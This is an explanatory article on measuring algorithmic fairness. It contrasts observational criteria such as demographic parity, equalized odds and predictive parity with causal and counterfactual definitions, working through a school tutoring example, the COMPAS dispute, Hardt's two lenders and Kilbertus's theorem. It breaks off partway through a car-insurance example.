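# Observational and Interventional Measures of Algorithmic Fairness: Estimating What-If Predictions from Data

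## Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether systems that make predictions or decisions about people treat some groups worse than others, and how to measure the difference. These systems help officials and firms decide whom to release on bail, which reports of child neglect to investigate, which patients to treat and who gets a loan. For most fairness measures, an analyst compares groups using records of each person's group, the system's prediction and the outcome that followed. More recently, researchers have also studied what would have happened if something had been different, an approach that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) helped to start with *Counterfactual Fairness*.

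That "something" can be the person's race or sex, or a decision someone made about the person. Researchers call both kinds of question "counterfactual", so they are easy to mix up. A small example helps to keep them apart.

### A school with one tutor

Suppose 100 boys and 100 girls at a school are about to sit an exam. A model uses each pupil's earlier marks and attendance to flag those likely to fail. The school has a tutor, and every pupil the tutor teaches will pass. The sessions have room for 20 pupils and clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys can come. This situation comes from *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019); the head counts are only for illustration.

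| Pupils | Flag | Tutoring | Exam result | Result without tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 boys | no | no | pass | pass |
| 20 boys | yes | no | fail | fail |
| 20 boys | yes | yes | pass | fail |
| 60 girls | no | no | pass | pass |
| 40 girls | yes | no | fail | fail |

Nobody at a real school could fill in the last column for the 20 boys who had the tutor. They passed, and the school could only infer how they would have done without the tutor.

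One can ask three things about this model:

- Do its error rates differ by sex in the records?
- Would a pupil's flag change if the pupil's sex were different?
- Would a flagged pupil have failed without tutoring?

The records alone are enough to answer only the question about error rates. These rates do differ, since 20 of the boys who passed had a flag and none of the girls who passed did. The last column shows that the answer to the question about tutoring is yes for all 80 flagged pupils. The table doesn't show what the flags would be if a pupil's sex were different. Working that out would require knowing how sex affects marks and attendance.

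### Notation and the causal vocabulary

A is the protected attribute, here sex, and X is the set of features, here earlier marks and attendance. The model uses X to compute a score R and a prediction Ŷ, which is 1 if the student is flagged. D is the decision, 1 for tutoring, and Y is the observed outcome, 1 for failing the exam. Notation varies a good deal between papers. Coston and colleagues write T for the decision, and statisticians outside the fairness field often use A for the treatment, which is D here.

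The *joint distribution* of these variables lists how often each combination of values occurs. For the school, one entry is that 10 percent of pupils are boys with a flag, a tutor and a pass. A fairness measure is *observational* if we can compute it from the joint distribution of the recorded variables alone.

*Potential outcomes* extend the notation to things that did not happen. Y(0) is the result a pupil would get without tutoring, and Y(1) is the result with it. Every pupil has both, but the school sees only one. For a boy who had the tutor, the school sees Y(1) = 0, a pass, but cannot see his Y(0). For this reason, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) describe the whole approach as a missing-data problem in *Causal Inference*, a comparison of the main causal frameworks.

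A *structural causal model* describes where the data come from. It has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and some background noise, and a probability distribution for the noise. For the school the equations might be:

```
A ← U₁
X ← f(A, U₂)
Ŷ ← g(X)
D ← h(A, Ŷ, U₃)
Y ← k(X, D, U₄)
```

The U terms stand for everything outside the model, such as a pupil's luck on the day. Each arrow runs one way, so a change in tutoring can change the exam result, but not the reverse.

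A *causal graph* shows which variables enter each equation but not the equation's exact form. The school's graph has a chain A → X → Ŷ → D → Y, plus arrows from A to D and from X to Y. Most of the assumptions lie in the missing arrows, as Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) stress in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. This graph has no arrow directly from A to Y, which means it assumes that sex affects exam results only through marks, attendance and tutoring. An auditor who suspected the examiners of marking boys and girls differently would have to add that arrow.

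The *do-operator* represents an action from outside. To compute the effect of do(D = 0), we replace the equation for D with the constant 0 and leave the other equations alone, as if the school had cancelled tutoring. The result can differ from the failure rate among pupils who happened not to be tutored. Of the 180 pupils who had no tutoring, 60 failed, so P(Y = 1 | D = 0) is one third. With no tutoring for anyone, 80 of 200 would have failed, so P(Y = 1 | do(D = 0)) is 40 percent. The figures differ because the 20 pupils the school tutored would all have failed without it, so excluding them lowers the failure rate among the remaining 180.

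The same operation gives potential outcomes, since Y(0) is the value of k(X, 0, U₄). Carey and Wu (2022) note in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* that one can derive potential outcomes from a structural causal model but cannot recover the model from potential outcomes alone, since the model makes more assumptions about how the variables relate.

A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, which makes them go together even if neither affects the other. A *mediator* is a variable through which one variable affects another. At this school, earlier marks are both. They confound tutoring and exam results, because weak marks lead both to failure and to a flag, which leads to tutoring. They mediate between sex and the flag if boys and girls have had different help or different treatment in class. An analyst estimating the effect of tutoring should therefore compare pupils with similar marks,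 but one estimating the total effect of sex on the flag should not, because holding marks fixed removes the part of the effect that passes through them.

### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about data into three levels. *Association* concerns what one sees, typically written P(Y | D), such as how often pupils without a tutor fail. *Intervention* concerns what follows from an action, written P(Y | do(D)), such as how many pupils would fail if the school cancelled tutoring. *Counterfactual* questions concern how a past event would have turned out under different conditions, such as whether a boy who had a tutor and passed would have failed without one. The probability that he would have failed is P(Y(0) = 1 | D = 1, Y = 0), with the imagined outcome to the left of the bar and what actually happened to the right.

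Wang and colleagues repeat an example that shows how the upper two levels, interventions and counterfactuals, differ. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly guessing a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. As an intervention, guessing tails instead of heads is worth nothing, because the odds are the same. As a counterfactual, it is worth $10,000, because you lost with heads and so would have won with tails.

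*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) puts counterfactuals at the top level because a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and observations. It is difficult to use answers from a lower level to answer questions at a higher one.

*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives an example in which association misleads about intervention. An automated system decides which teachers to fire, and the concern is that it penalises those whose classes started the year at a low level. In the records, the firing rate is 5.8 percent for teachers of both low-starting and high-starting classes, so the system appears not to penalise either group. But the school's neighbourhood is a confounder, because it affects both the level of the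 class and the teacher's chance of being fired. The firing rate is highest, at 25 percent, for teachers with low-starting classes in rich neighbourhoods, but there are few of these teachers. If every teacher had taught a low-starting class, 13 percent would have been fired, about three times the rate of about 4.4 percent if every teacher had taught a high-starting class.

Experiments do not always settle counterfactuals either. Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example that also applies to a school. Suppose a school assigns tutoring by lottery, and half the pupils fail in both the tutored and untutored groups. The tutor may make no difference to anyone, or may help half the pupils pass who would otherwise have failed and cause the other half to fail who would otherwise have passed. Both explanations fit the results, and no further experiment on tutoring could tell them apart. But they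 give opposite answers to a parent who wants to know whether the tutor is to blame for a tutored pupil's failure. Under the first explanation, the pupil would have failed anyway, while under the second, the pupil would have passed without the tutor.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their Causal Hierarchy Theorem that, for almost all structural causal models with a finite set of variables and no feedback loops, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost all" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Ibeling and Icard (2021) reach a similar result using a different mathematical approach in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*.

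The theorem means that the data must be combined with assumptions, such as a causal graph, and that someone has to defend those assumptions on other grounds. Causal inference is still possible, and some higher-level questions can still be answered.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places outcomes under one treatment among people who received another on the counterfactual level. An example is how many of the boys who had the tutor would have failed without him. Yet Wang and colleagues show that fairly ordinary assumptions are enough to compute such outcomes. A quantity's level indicates what kind of knowledge it generally requires, which is a rough guide to how hard it will be to compute in a given case.

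### Identification and estimation

Answering a what-if question from data takes two steps, which fail in different ways. The first is *identification*, which means showing that the what-if quantity equals some expression in observable data under stated assumptions. The second is *estimation*, which means closely approximating the value of that expression from a limited sample.

Take the share of pupils who would fail if the school cancelled tutoring. An analyst without the last column of the table can still find it. Split the pupils by sex and flag, and look only at those who had no tutor. Every flagged pupil among them failed, boys and girls alike, and nobody else did. Flagged pupils make up 40 percent of the school, so the answer is 40 percent, which agrees with the hidden column. In general the recipe is

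P(Y = 1 | do(D = 0)) = Σ P(Y = 1 | D = 0, group) × P(group),

where the sum runs over the groups of similar pupils. The left side is about a school that does not exist and the right side is about the records.

Three assumptions connect the two sides. *Consistency* means that the observed result of a pupil who went without tutoring is that pupil's Y(0), and that one pupil's tutoring does not affect another's result. *Exchangeability* means that, within each group of similar pupils, who got the tutor was unrelated to who would have failed without one. If teachers had picked the flagged boys with the most supportive parents, this assumption could fail, and we could not tell from the records. *Positivity* means that every kind of pupil had some chance of the decision in question. This holds for going without a tutor but fails for having one, because no girl had a tutor. We therefore cannot estimate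 from the records how tutoring would affect girls unless we assume that it affects them as it does boys.

More data would not fix that, because a thousand schools with the same timetable would still contain no tutored girls. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) likewise argue in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that statistical measures of fairness alone cannot separate the mechanisms behind a disparity, even with unlimited data.

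Estimation problems shrink as data grow, but they can still be serious. Counting is enough for 200 pupils in four groups. Coston and colleagues, however, worked with over 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline, each with more than 1,000 features, and few calls are likely to match on all of them. The analyst therefore has to model how outcomes or decisions depend on the features, and a wrong model gives a wrong answer even if the identification argument is sound.

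### Two things called "counterfactual fairness"

Kusner and colleagues call a prediction about a person counterfactually fair if it would be the same had that person belonged to a different group. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses the term in the same sense. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022) use it differently in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, which studies a hospital's COVID-19 risk model. They ask how well the model predicts what would happen to patients without treatment, and whether it does so equally well for every group. Their counterfactual changes a patient's treatment and leaves race and sex as they are. Wastvedt and colleagues warn readers about the "similarly named area of work", as do Coston and colleagues and Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) in *Fairness in Risk Assessment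 Instruments*.

The two literatures differ in which variables they treat as the treatment and the outcome. In studies of changing the protected attribute, the attribute is the treatment and the prediction or decision is the outcome. In studies of changing the decision, the decision is the treatment and the outcome is something that happens later, such as an exam result.

An *attribute intervention* is a what-if question about how Ŷ or D would change if we changed A, or a signal of it such as a name on a form. For example, would this girl's flag change if she were a boy? A *decision intervention* is a what-if question about how Y would change if we changed D, such as whether she would fail without a tutor.

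The two standards can conflict for the same pupil. Coston and colleagues imagine a girl who is likely to fail because her parents or earlier teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. Her flag is unfair by the attribute standard because it depends on her sex, but it is also correct, since she will fail without help. A school that treated her as if she had been a boy all along might decide that she doesn't need a tutor.

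## Measures computed from observed data and what they cannot tell apart

Researchers have proposed dozens of observational measures, but most are variants of three. One compares how often a model flags the members of each group, another compares how often it is wrong about people who had the same outcome, and another compares how often its flags prove right. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, writes all three as statements of independence:

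```
Demographic parity:   Ŷ ⊥ A
Equalized odds:       Ŷ ⊥ A | Y
Predictive parity:    Y ⊥ A | Ŷ
```

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", so knowing one variable does not help predict the other. The bar (|) means "among people with the same value of".

At the school, *demographic parity* requires the model to flag the same share of boys as of girls. *Equalized odds*, named in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), requires this separately among pupils who fail and among pupils who pass. Boys and girls must then have the same *false negative rate*, the share of failing pupils the model did not flag, and the same *false positive rate*, the share of passing pupils it flagged.

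*Predictive parity* instead compares pupils who received the same prediction. Flagged boys and flagged girls should fail at the same rate, and so should unflagged boys and unflagged girls. The share of flagged pupils who fail is the model's *precision*, or positive predictive value. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses "predictive parity" for equal precision alone. For a score with many values, the closest equivalent is *calibration* within groups. In each group, 70 percent of the people who score 0.7 should have the outcome, for example.

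Each measure has a known weakness. An employer could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully among the men and at random among the women, as long as it hired both at the same rate. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups' outcome rates differ. Equalized odds always allows a perfect predictor, but it uses the recorded outcome as the standard of who deserved what, and that record may reflect earlier injustice. Requiring predictive parity may change very little, because a model trained only for accuracy often satisfies it or comes close. Such a model tends to be calibrated for any group that can be inferred from its inputs.

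Researchers in educational testing worked out similar fairness criteria in the 1960s and 1970s to judge whether admission tests were fair to black students. In 1971 the psychologist Richard Darlington set out four such criteria and argued that they conflict except in degenerate cases.

### The school's error rates

The school's records are enough to compute all three measures.

| | Boys | Girls |
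|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 40/100 = 40% | 40/100 = 40% |
| Share who failed | 20/100 = 20% | 40/100 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 20/80 = 25% | 0/60 = 0% |
| False negative rate | 0/20 = 0% | 0/40 = 0% |
| Precision | 20/40 = 50% | 40/40 = 100% |

The model satisfies demographic parity and fails the other two. Its 20 false positives among boys are the boys whom the tutor got through the exam, but an auditor with only these records would probably conclude that the model raises too many false alarms about boys. If the tutor had had room for 30 boys, the same model's false positive rate for boys would have risen to 30/90, or 33 percent, and its precision for boys would have dropped to 25 percent.

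After the tutor halved the boys' failures, a model with equal flag rates could not have equal precision for boys and girls. Every pupil who failed had been flagged. Boys had as many flags as girls but half as many failures, so their flags were right only half as often. *Classification* proves that, in general, demographic parity and predictive parity cannot both hold if outcome rates differ between groups. Demographic parity and equalized odds are also incompatible in that case, provided that the outcome is binary and the prediction is at all related to it.

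### COMPAS and the conflict between measures

Equalized odds and predictive parity also conflict, which became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida uses it to help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 reporters compared the scores with later arrests. The table gives the figures from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counts any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending.

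| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

The reporters concluded that COMPAS was biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a higher-risk score as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It objected that the reporters' statistics ignore the groups' different rates of reoffending, and maintained that the scores are equally accurate for both groups. It relied on predictive parity, which COMPAS roughly satisfies.

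Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova showed why with an identity that holds in any group, where p is the *base rate*, meaning the share of the group with the outcome, and PPV is the precision:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people as shares of the group. The model correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by 1 − p, the share without the outcome, gives the false positive rate. For the boys at the school, this is 0.25 × 1 × 1, the 25 percent in the table.

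If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, the identity implies that their false positive rates differ. If COMPAS had had the same precision and false negative rate for black defendants as for white defendants, the false positive rate would still have been 38 percent for black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants, solely because black defendants had a higher base rate.

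Closing the gap while keeping precision equal is possible, but Chouldechova calculated that the false negative rate for black defendants would have to rise to about 70 percent, so the tool would miss most of those who went on to reoffend. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ.

The same conflict arises for scores that are probabilities. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) studied calibration within groups and two conditions that generalise equal error rates: people who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not have it. They proved that all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

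A short calculation shows why. Let s₁ be the average score of people with the outcome and s₀ the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀, and therefore p × (1 − s₁) = (1 − p) × s₀.

If s₁ and s₀ are the same in both groups, this equation has only one solution for p, so the base rates must be equal too. The exception is perfect prediction, where s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0.

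Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) describes these two exceptions as "virtually never met" in practice. Adjusting a finished model cannot avoid the problem either, as *Fairness Theatre* (2026) points out about early warning systems that an outside vendor controls.

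*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates a calibrated score for 20,000 people in two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. At every cut-off, the group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer false negatives. Someone therefore has to decide which measure matters for the decision being made. The book suggests that false positives matter most for detention, since each one is a person held who would not have offended. It suggests that false negatives matter most for a screening test that only leads to a second look. A doctor who reads the score directly needs it to be calibrated.

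### What the measures take for granted

Observational measures need no causal model, but they do need good records.

These measures require the recorded outcome to be the outcome of interest. In the COMPAS data, "reoffending" means a new arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 in which police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so the data probably record many people who reoffended as not having done so. If police catch offenders of one race more often than offenders of another, a comparison of error rates between races partly reflects that difference in policing. The identity above still holds because it is arithmetic, but it applies to arrests rather than reoffending.

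The records must also put people in the right groups. ProPublica used the race that the county sheriff's office had assigned to each defendant, which may differ from how defendants see themselves. The choice of categories also matters, because a tool could have equal error rates for men and women, and for black and white defendants, but much higher ones for black women. Carey and Wu (2022) similarly point out in *The Fairness Field Guide* that these measures give a guarantee only to the average member of a group, not to any particular person or subgroup.

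The sample should represent the people on whom the system is used. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake over cut-off dates had left too many reoffenders in the reporters' two-year data. Correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. It also changes precision, which the company relied on, because precision depends on the mix of reoffenders and others among people with high scores. The false positive and false negative rates, on which the charge of bias was based, hardly change, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among those who did.

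*Classification* adds the easily missed assumption that the prediction does not affect the outcome. Its example of a violation is a college that uses a model to predict which students will drop out and then helps them stay. The school with one tutor breaks the same assumption, which is why its error rates are misleading. In other settings, the outcome is missing. For example, a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

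### Why auditors use them anyway

These measures are popular because anyone with the records can check them. With two groups, a yes-or-no prediction and a yes-or-no outcome, the joint distribution consists of eight numbers, and every measure above can be computed from them. Two auditors with the same records will get the same answer, even if they disagree about the causes of crime or the effects of schooling.

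An auditor does not need to see inside the system either. Hardt and colleagues showed this with FICO credit scores, whose formula is a trade secret, using published statistics on about 300,000 people that gave the distribution of scores and the default rate for each racial group. With one cut-off for everybody, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify for a loan than their white or Asian counterparts.

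They also estimated how much profit a lender would make under each measure. A single cut-off for everybody earned 99.3 percent of the maximum profit, equalized odds 80.2 percent, and demographic parity 69.8 percent. *Equal opportunity*, a weaker version of equalized odds that applies only to people who would repay, earned 92.8 percent. These figures depend on an assumed ratio between the cost of a default and the gain from a good loan, but not on any explanation of why the groups' scores differ.

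In the same paper, Hardt and colleagues call a measure "oblivious" if it is observational and does not use the features X. They describe two lenders that no oblivious measure can tell apart, even though the lenders seem to deserve different verdicts.

### Two lenders with identical records

In both cases a lender wants to predict who will repay. To keep the formulas short, A and Y take the values −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, and Y = 1 means the person repays. "Noise" is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each lender could use either R*, the most accurate score available, or R̃, the most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds.

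In the *language scenario*, the lender knows which language each person speaks at home, X₁, and this reveals their group exactly, so X₁ = A. The lender also knows each person's financial record, X₂, which reflects whether they are the kind of person who repays and is connected with their group only through that.

```
A  is 1 or −1, with equal probability
P(Y = y | A = a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ay))
X₂ = Y + noise

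R* = A + X₂
R̃  = X₂
```

The groups repay at very different rates. For y = 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88, when a = 1 and 0.12 when a = −1. A lender who wants accuracy will therefore add A to the financial record. That looks like profiling, and R̃, which uses only the record, seems to be the fair choice.

In the *income scenario*, the lender knows people's income, X₃. Income differs between the groups, and the chance of repaying depends only on income.

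```
A  is 1 or −1, with equal probability
X₃ = A + 1 + noise   with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2A))
     A − 1 + noise   otherwise
P(Y = y | X₃ = x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2xy))

R* = X₃
R̃  = X₃ − A
```

Here the most accurate score is income itself, so two people with the same income get the same score whatever their group. The equalized-odds score uses group membership. It subtracts a point for everyone in the better-off group and adds a point for everyone in the other, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination".

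Despite these differences, A, Y, R* and R̃ have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. One can check this by building up the distribution piece by piece.

Group membership is a fair coin flip in each scenario. In the language scenario, R* equals A + Y + noise. In the group with A = 1, the 88 percent of people who repay have scores centred on 2, and the 12 percent who default have scores centred on 0. In the group with A = −1, the 12 percent who repay have scores centred on 0, and the 88 percent who default have scores centred on −2. The income formula gives each group the same mixture of two bell curves, with the same centres and weights.

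In both scenarios, a person with R* = r repays with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2r)), whichever group they are in. This is true by definition in the income scenario and follows from Bayes' rule in the language scenario. Without the financial record, the odds that someone in group a will repay are exp(2a), which is about 7.4 to 1 for a = 1 and 1 to 7.4 for a = −1. The record is centred on 1 for people who repay and on −1 for people who default, so seeing X₂ = x multiplies the odds by exp(2x). The odds are then exp(2(a + x)), and since the score r is a + x, they equal exp(2r), which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2r)).

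Finally, R̃ equals R* − A in both scenarios, so if the other three variables match, it matches too.

Everyone with R* = 0 has a 50 percent chance of repaying, in either group and in either scenario. In the income scenario, they all have the same income. In the language scenario, a person with A = 1 can reach this score with a financial record of −1, while a person in the other group needs a record of 1, so the lender demands a much better record from the second person because of the language they speak at home.

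| Score | Language scenario | Income scenario | Equalized odds | Same repayment rate at each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R* | Record plus group | Income only | No | Yes |
| R̃ | Record only | Income minus group | Yes | No |

The two right-hand columns apply to both scenarios. Anyone who requires equalized odds will therefore reject R* in both, even where the lender looks only at income. If the requirement is instead equal repayment rates at each score, R* passes in both, even where the lender looks at language. Demographic parity doesn't distinguish the scenarios either, because both scores fail it in each.

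Even with every feature, an auditor could not tell the scenarios apart from the data alone. If we give each scenario all three columns by setting X₁ = A, X₂ = R̃ and X₃ = R*, the full tables still have the same distribution, with X₃ equal to the sum of X₁ and X₂ in each. The scenarios differ in whether income is something in the world that affects repayment or only a total that the lender calculated from language and a financial record. The auditor can learn this only by asking what the columns mean and where they came from.

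### Kilbertus's theorem and faithfulness

Hardt and colleagues left the difference between their scenarios to intuition. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) defined it. They say a score shows *unresolved discrimination* if the protected attribute affects it along some route that does not pass through a variable we accept as a legitimate reason for a difference.

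If we accept income as such a reason, there is no unresolved discrimination in the income scenario, because group membership affects R* only through income. There is unresolved discrimination in the language scenario, because the lender adds group membership to the score directly. Since the data are the same in both scenarios, no measure computed from the data can give the right answer in both.

This proves their Theorem 1. Even if we know the joint distribution of the protected attribute, the outcome and all the features, and have agreed which features count as legitimate reasons, no observational criterion can generally determine whether the most accurate score shows unresolved discrimination. This also holds for the most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds. The theorem assumes that we know the distribution exactly, so collecting more records of the same kind cannot help.

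The example arguably depends on a coincidence. Analysts who try to recover a causal graph from data usually assume *faithfulness*, which means that any independence between variables in the data follows from the structure of the graph. This rules out cases in which two influences happen to cancel exactly. Under faithfulness, analysts can narrow the possible graphs to those that imply the independences found in the data. The graphs for the language and income scenarios imply different independences, so under this assumption they could not have produced the same data.

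Faithfulness fails in both scenarios because each contains an independence that its graph does not imply. In the language scenario, the graph has an arrow from A to Y, but A and Y are independent among people with the same R*. In the income scenario, the formula for R̃ contains A, but R̃ and A are independent among people with the same outcome.

Such an exact cancellation would be a fluke in nature, where a slight change in the numbers would normally destroy it. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that it is ordinary in predictors that people design. The most accurate score already uses all the information that group membership carries about repayment, so repayment is independent of group once the score is known. If repayment in the language scenario depended more strongly on group, the most accurate score would give A more weight and the independence would return. The equalized-odds score is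 independent of A among people with the same outcome because its designer required it to be. An auditor of a well-built model should therefore be slow to assume faithfulness for the model's scores, even if the assumption is reasonable for the features.

Because the theorem includes the word "generally", a single pair of scenarios is enough to prove it, and it does not imply that every dataset is this ambiguous. Kilbertus and colleagues note that under some established conditions one can detect unresolved discrimination from observational data, but the auditor has to justify those conditions from outside the data.

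### What a disparity still reveals

The theorem also does not remove the disparities. Suppose that each lender approves everyone with R* above 0. In both scenarios, the lender then approves 98 percent of the people who would repay in the group with A = 1, but only 50 percent of those who would repay in the other group. This difference matters to a creditworthy person whom the lender turns away, whichever scenario holds.

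With R̃ and the same cut-off, the lender would approve 84 percent of such people in each group, and the accuracy of its predictions would fall from 92 percent to 84 percent. One can calculate both the size of the gap and the accuracy lost by closing it this way from the records. But one can't tell from them whether the lender caused the gap by using people's language, or whether the gap began with unequal incomes and the lender passed it on. The remedies would differ. In the first case the lender could stop using language, and in the second it might look for better evidence about the people it now rejects.

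Hardt and colleagues conclude from their own example that neither satisfying nor violating equalized odds proves whether a system is fair, but that a violation is a reason to investigate. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, call equalized odds and related criteria "ultimately misleading". That seems right if someone treats the measure as proof that a system is fair or unfair, as the school's records show. It seems too strong if the measure is only used to decide where to look, since an auditor who looked into the boys' false positives would soon discover the tutor.

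Recent work mostly takes this middle position. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, distinguishes detecting a disparity from explaining it, and considers observational measures valuable only for detection. Suk's example is an exam question that one group gets wrong more often than another. The question may be biased, the groups may differ in the ability it tests, or both, and the association does not distinguish these explanations. *Causal Humility* (2026) adds unequal opportunity and measurement error to the possible explanations. It also points out that statistical criteria are useful because people can measure a disparity before they agree on its cause.

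Observed data can sometimes show that a system is causally unfair, provided we add a causal assumption. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) assumes no confounding and shows that a single test of conditional independence then applies to several causal definitions of fairness as well as to the observational one. If the data fail the test, the system violates all of these definitions, but if they pass, causal fairness remains "undecidable" because an unfair system could have produced the same records.

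## Asking what would change if a person's group were different

To find out whether group membership affects a model's predictions, an analyst can compare two imaginary versions of the same population. In one everybody belongs to one group, and in the other everybody belongs to the other. The difference in how often the model flags people is the *total effect* of A on the prediction:

Total effect = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 0))

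It is total because it covers every route by which A can affect Ŷ, including through marks, income or anything else A influences.

At the school with one tutor, the model flags 40 percent of boys and 40 percent of girls. If sex and the flag have no common cause, the total effect of sex on the flag is the difference between these rates, which is zero. This could be because no pupil's flag depends on sex, but it could also be that, of every 100 boys, the 40 who are flagged would not be if they were girls, while 40 of the other 60 would be. Kusner and colleagues reject average effects as a standard of fairness because a model could meet that standard while treating half the population much worse on account of their group and the other half much better.

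*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) ranks the requirements by strength. The weakest requires that the average decision for the whole population would be the same whichever group everyone belonged to. A stronger one requires this among people with the same recorded data, and the strongest requires it for each person. The stronger requirements imply the weaker ones, but they need more assumptions about how particular people would have differed.

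### Changing a signal of group membership

It is hard to say what changing someone's race would even mean, so Kilbertus and colleagues suggest changing a *proxy* for it, such as a name or the language a person speaks at home. Formally, a proxy is any variable that A affects and that we choose to label as one. In practice it should be clearly defined, closely related to A, and something that we think should not influence the score. If we write P for the proxy inside the brackets, a score R shows no *proxy discrimination* when

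P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′.

Suppose an employer scores job applicants using ratings from their referees, X, and P measures from 0 to 1 how strongly an applicant's name suggests a minority group. Kilbertus and colleagues work through a linear model of this shape:

```
P = α_P × A + N_P
X = α_X × A + β × P + N_X
R = λ_P × P + λ_X × X
```

The N terms are noise, and the employer chooses the weights λ_P and λ_X. To see how the name affects the score, we set P to p and substitute the equation for X into the one for R:

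R = (λ_P + λ_X β) p + λ_X (α_X A + N_X)

The name has no effect on the score only if λ_P = −λ_X β, which makes its direct weight cancel its influence through the ratings. The score is then λ_X (X − βP). If referees take off 2 points for a minority name, β is −2, and the employer has to add 2 points back to the ratings of candidates with such names. An employer who ignored names would pass on the referees' penalty. Ignoring a proxy is enough only when the proxy affects none of the features.

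The term α_X A remains in the score. If minority applicants also get lower ratings for some reason unrelated to their names, this definition does not remove that difference. That difference also makes β hard to estimate. Suppose the other reason lowers minority applicants' ratings by 3 points, and that all minority applicants, and nobody else, have minority names. The average ratings for the two groups of names then differ by 5 points, and an employer who added 5 back would overcorrect for the name by 3.

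### Who has to justify a difference

Proxy discrimination reflects what Kilbertus and colleagues call the *benevolent* viewpoint, in which every route from A to the score is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. Unresolved discrimination, which we used to distinguish the two lenders, reflects their *skeptic* viewpoint. In that viewpoint, every route is objectionable unless it passes through a *resolving variable*, one that A influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory.

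Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Adjusted for department, the admission rate was slightly higher for women than for men. If we treat choice of department as resolving, only an effect of sex that bypasses this choice would count as unresolved discrimination.

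The two viewpoints disagree about variables that nobody has labelled. If a loan model uses postcodes and race affects where people live, a skeptic objects to it until someone justifies using postcodes, while a benevolent auditor accepts it until someone shows that postcodes are a proxy for race. The skeptic's requirement is a causal counterpart of demographic parity if there are no resolving variables, and of equalized odds if the true outcome is the only resolving variable.

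A ban on using group membership (A) can make unresolved discrimination harder to remove. Suppose an employer accepts qualifications as a resolving variable, and both qualifications and A affect referees' ratings. An employer who may use A can subtract its direct effect from the ratings and keep the information they contain about qualifications. In Kilbertus and colleagues' linear example, the solution without A is to give the ratings no weight, which discards that information too.

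### Counterfactual fairness

Neither of these definitions requires a claim about what would have happened to a particular person. *Counterfactual fairness* does. Write Ŷ(A←a′) for the prediction someone would have received in group a′. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for everyone in group a with features x,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. The facts to the right of the bar are the same on both sides because the comparison is between two versions of the same person.

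Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Members of one group, A = 1, also like red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. The insurer sees the car and not the aggression, U. With numbers chosen for illustration:

```
X = 2A + U     redness of the car
Y = 3U         accident costs, in hundreds of dollars
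```

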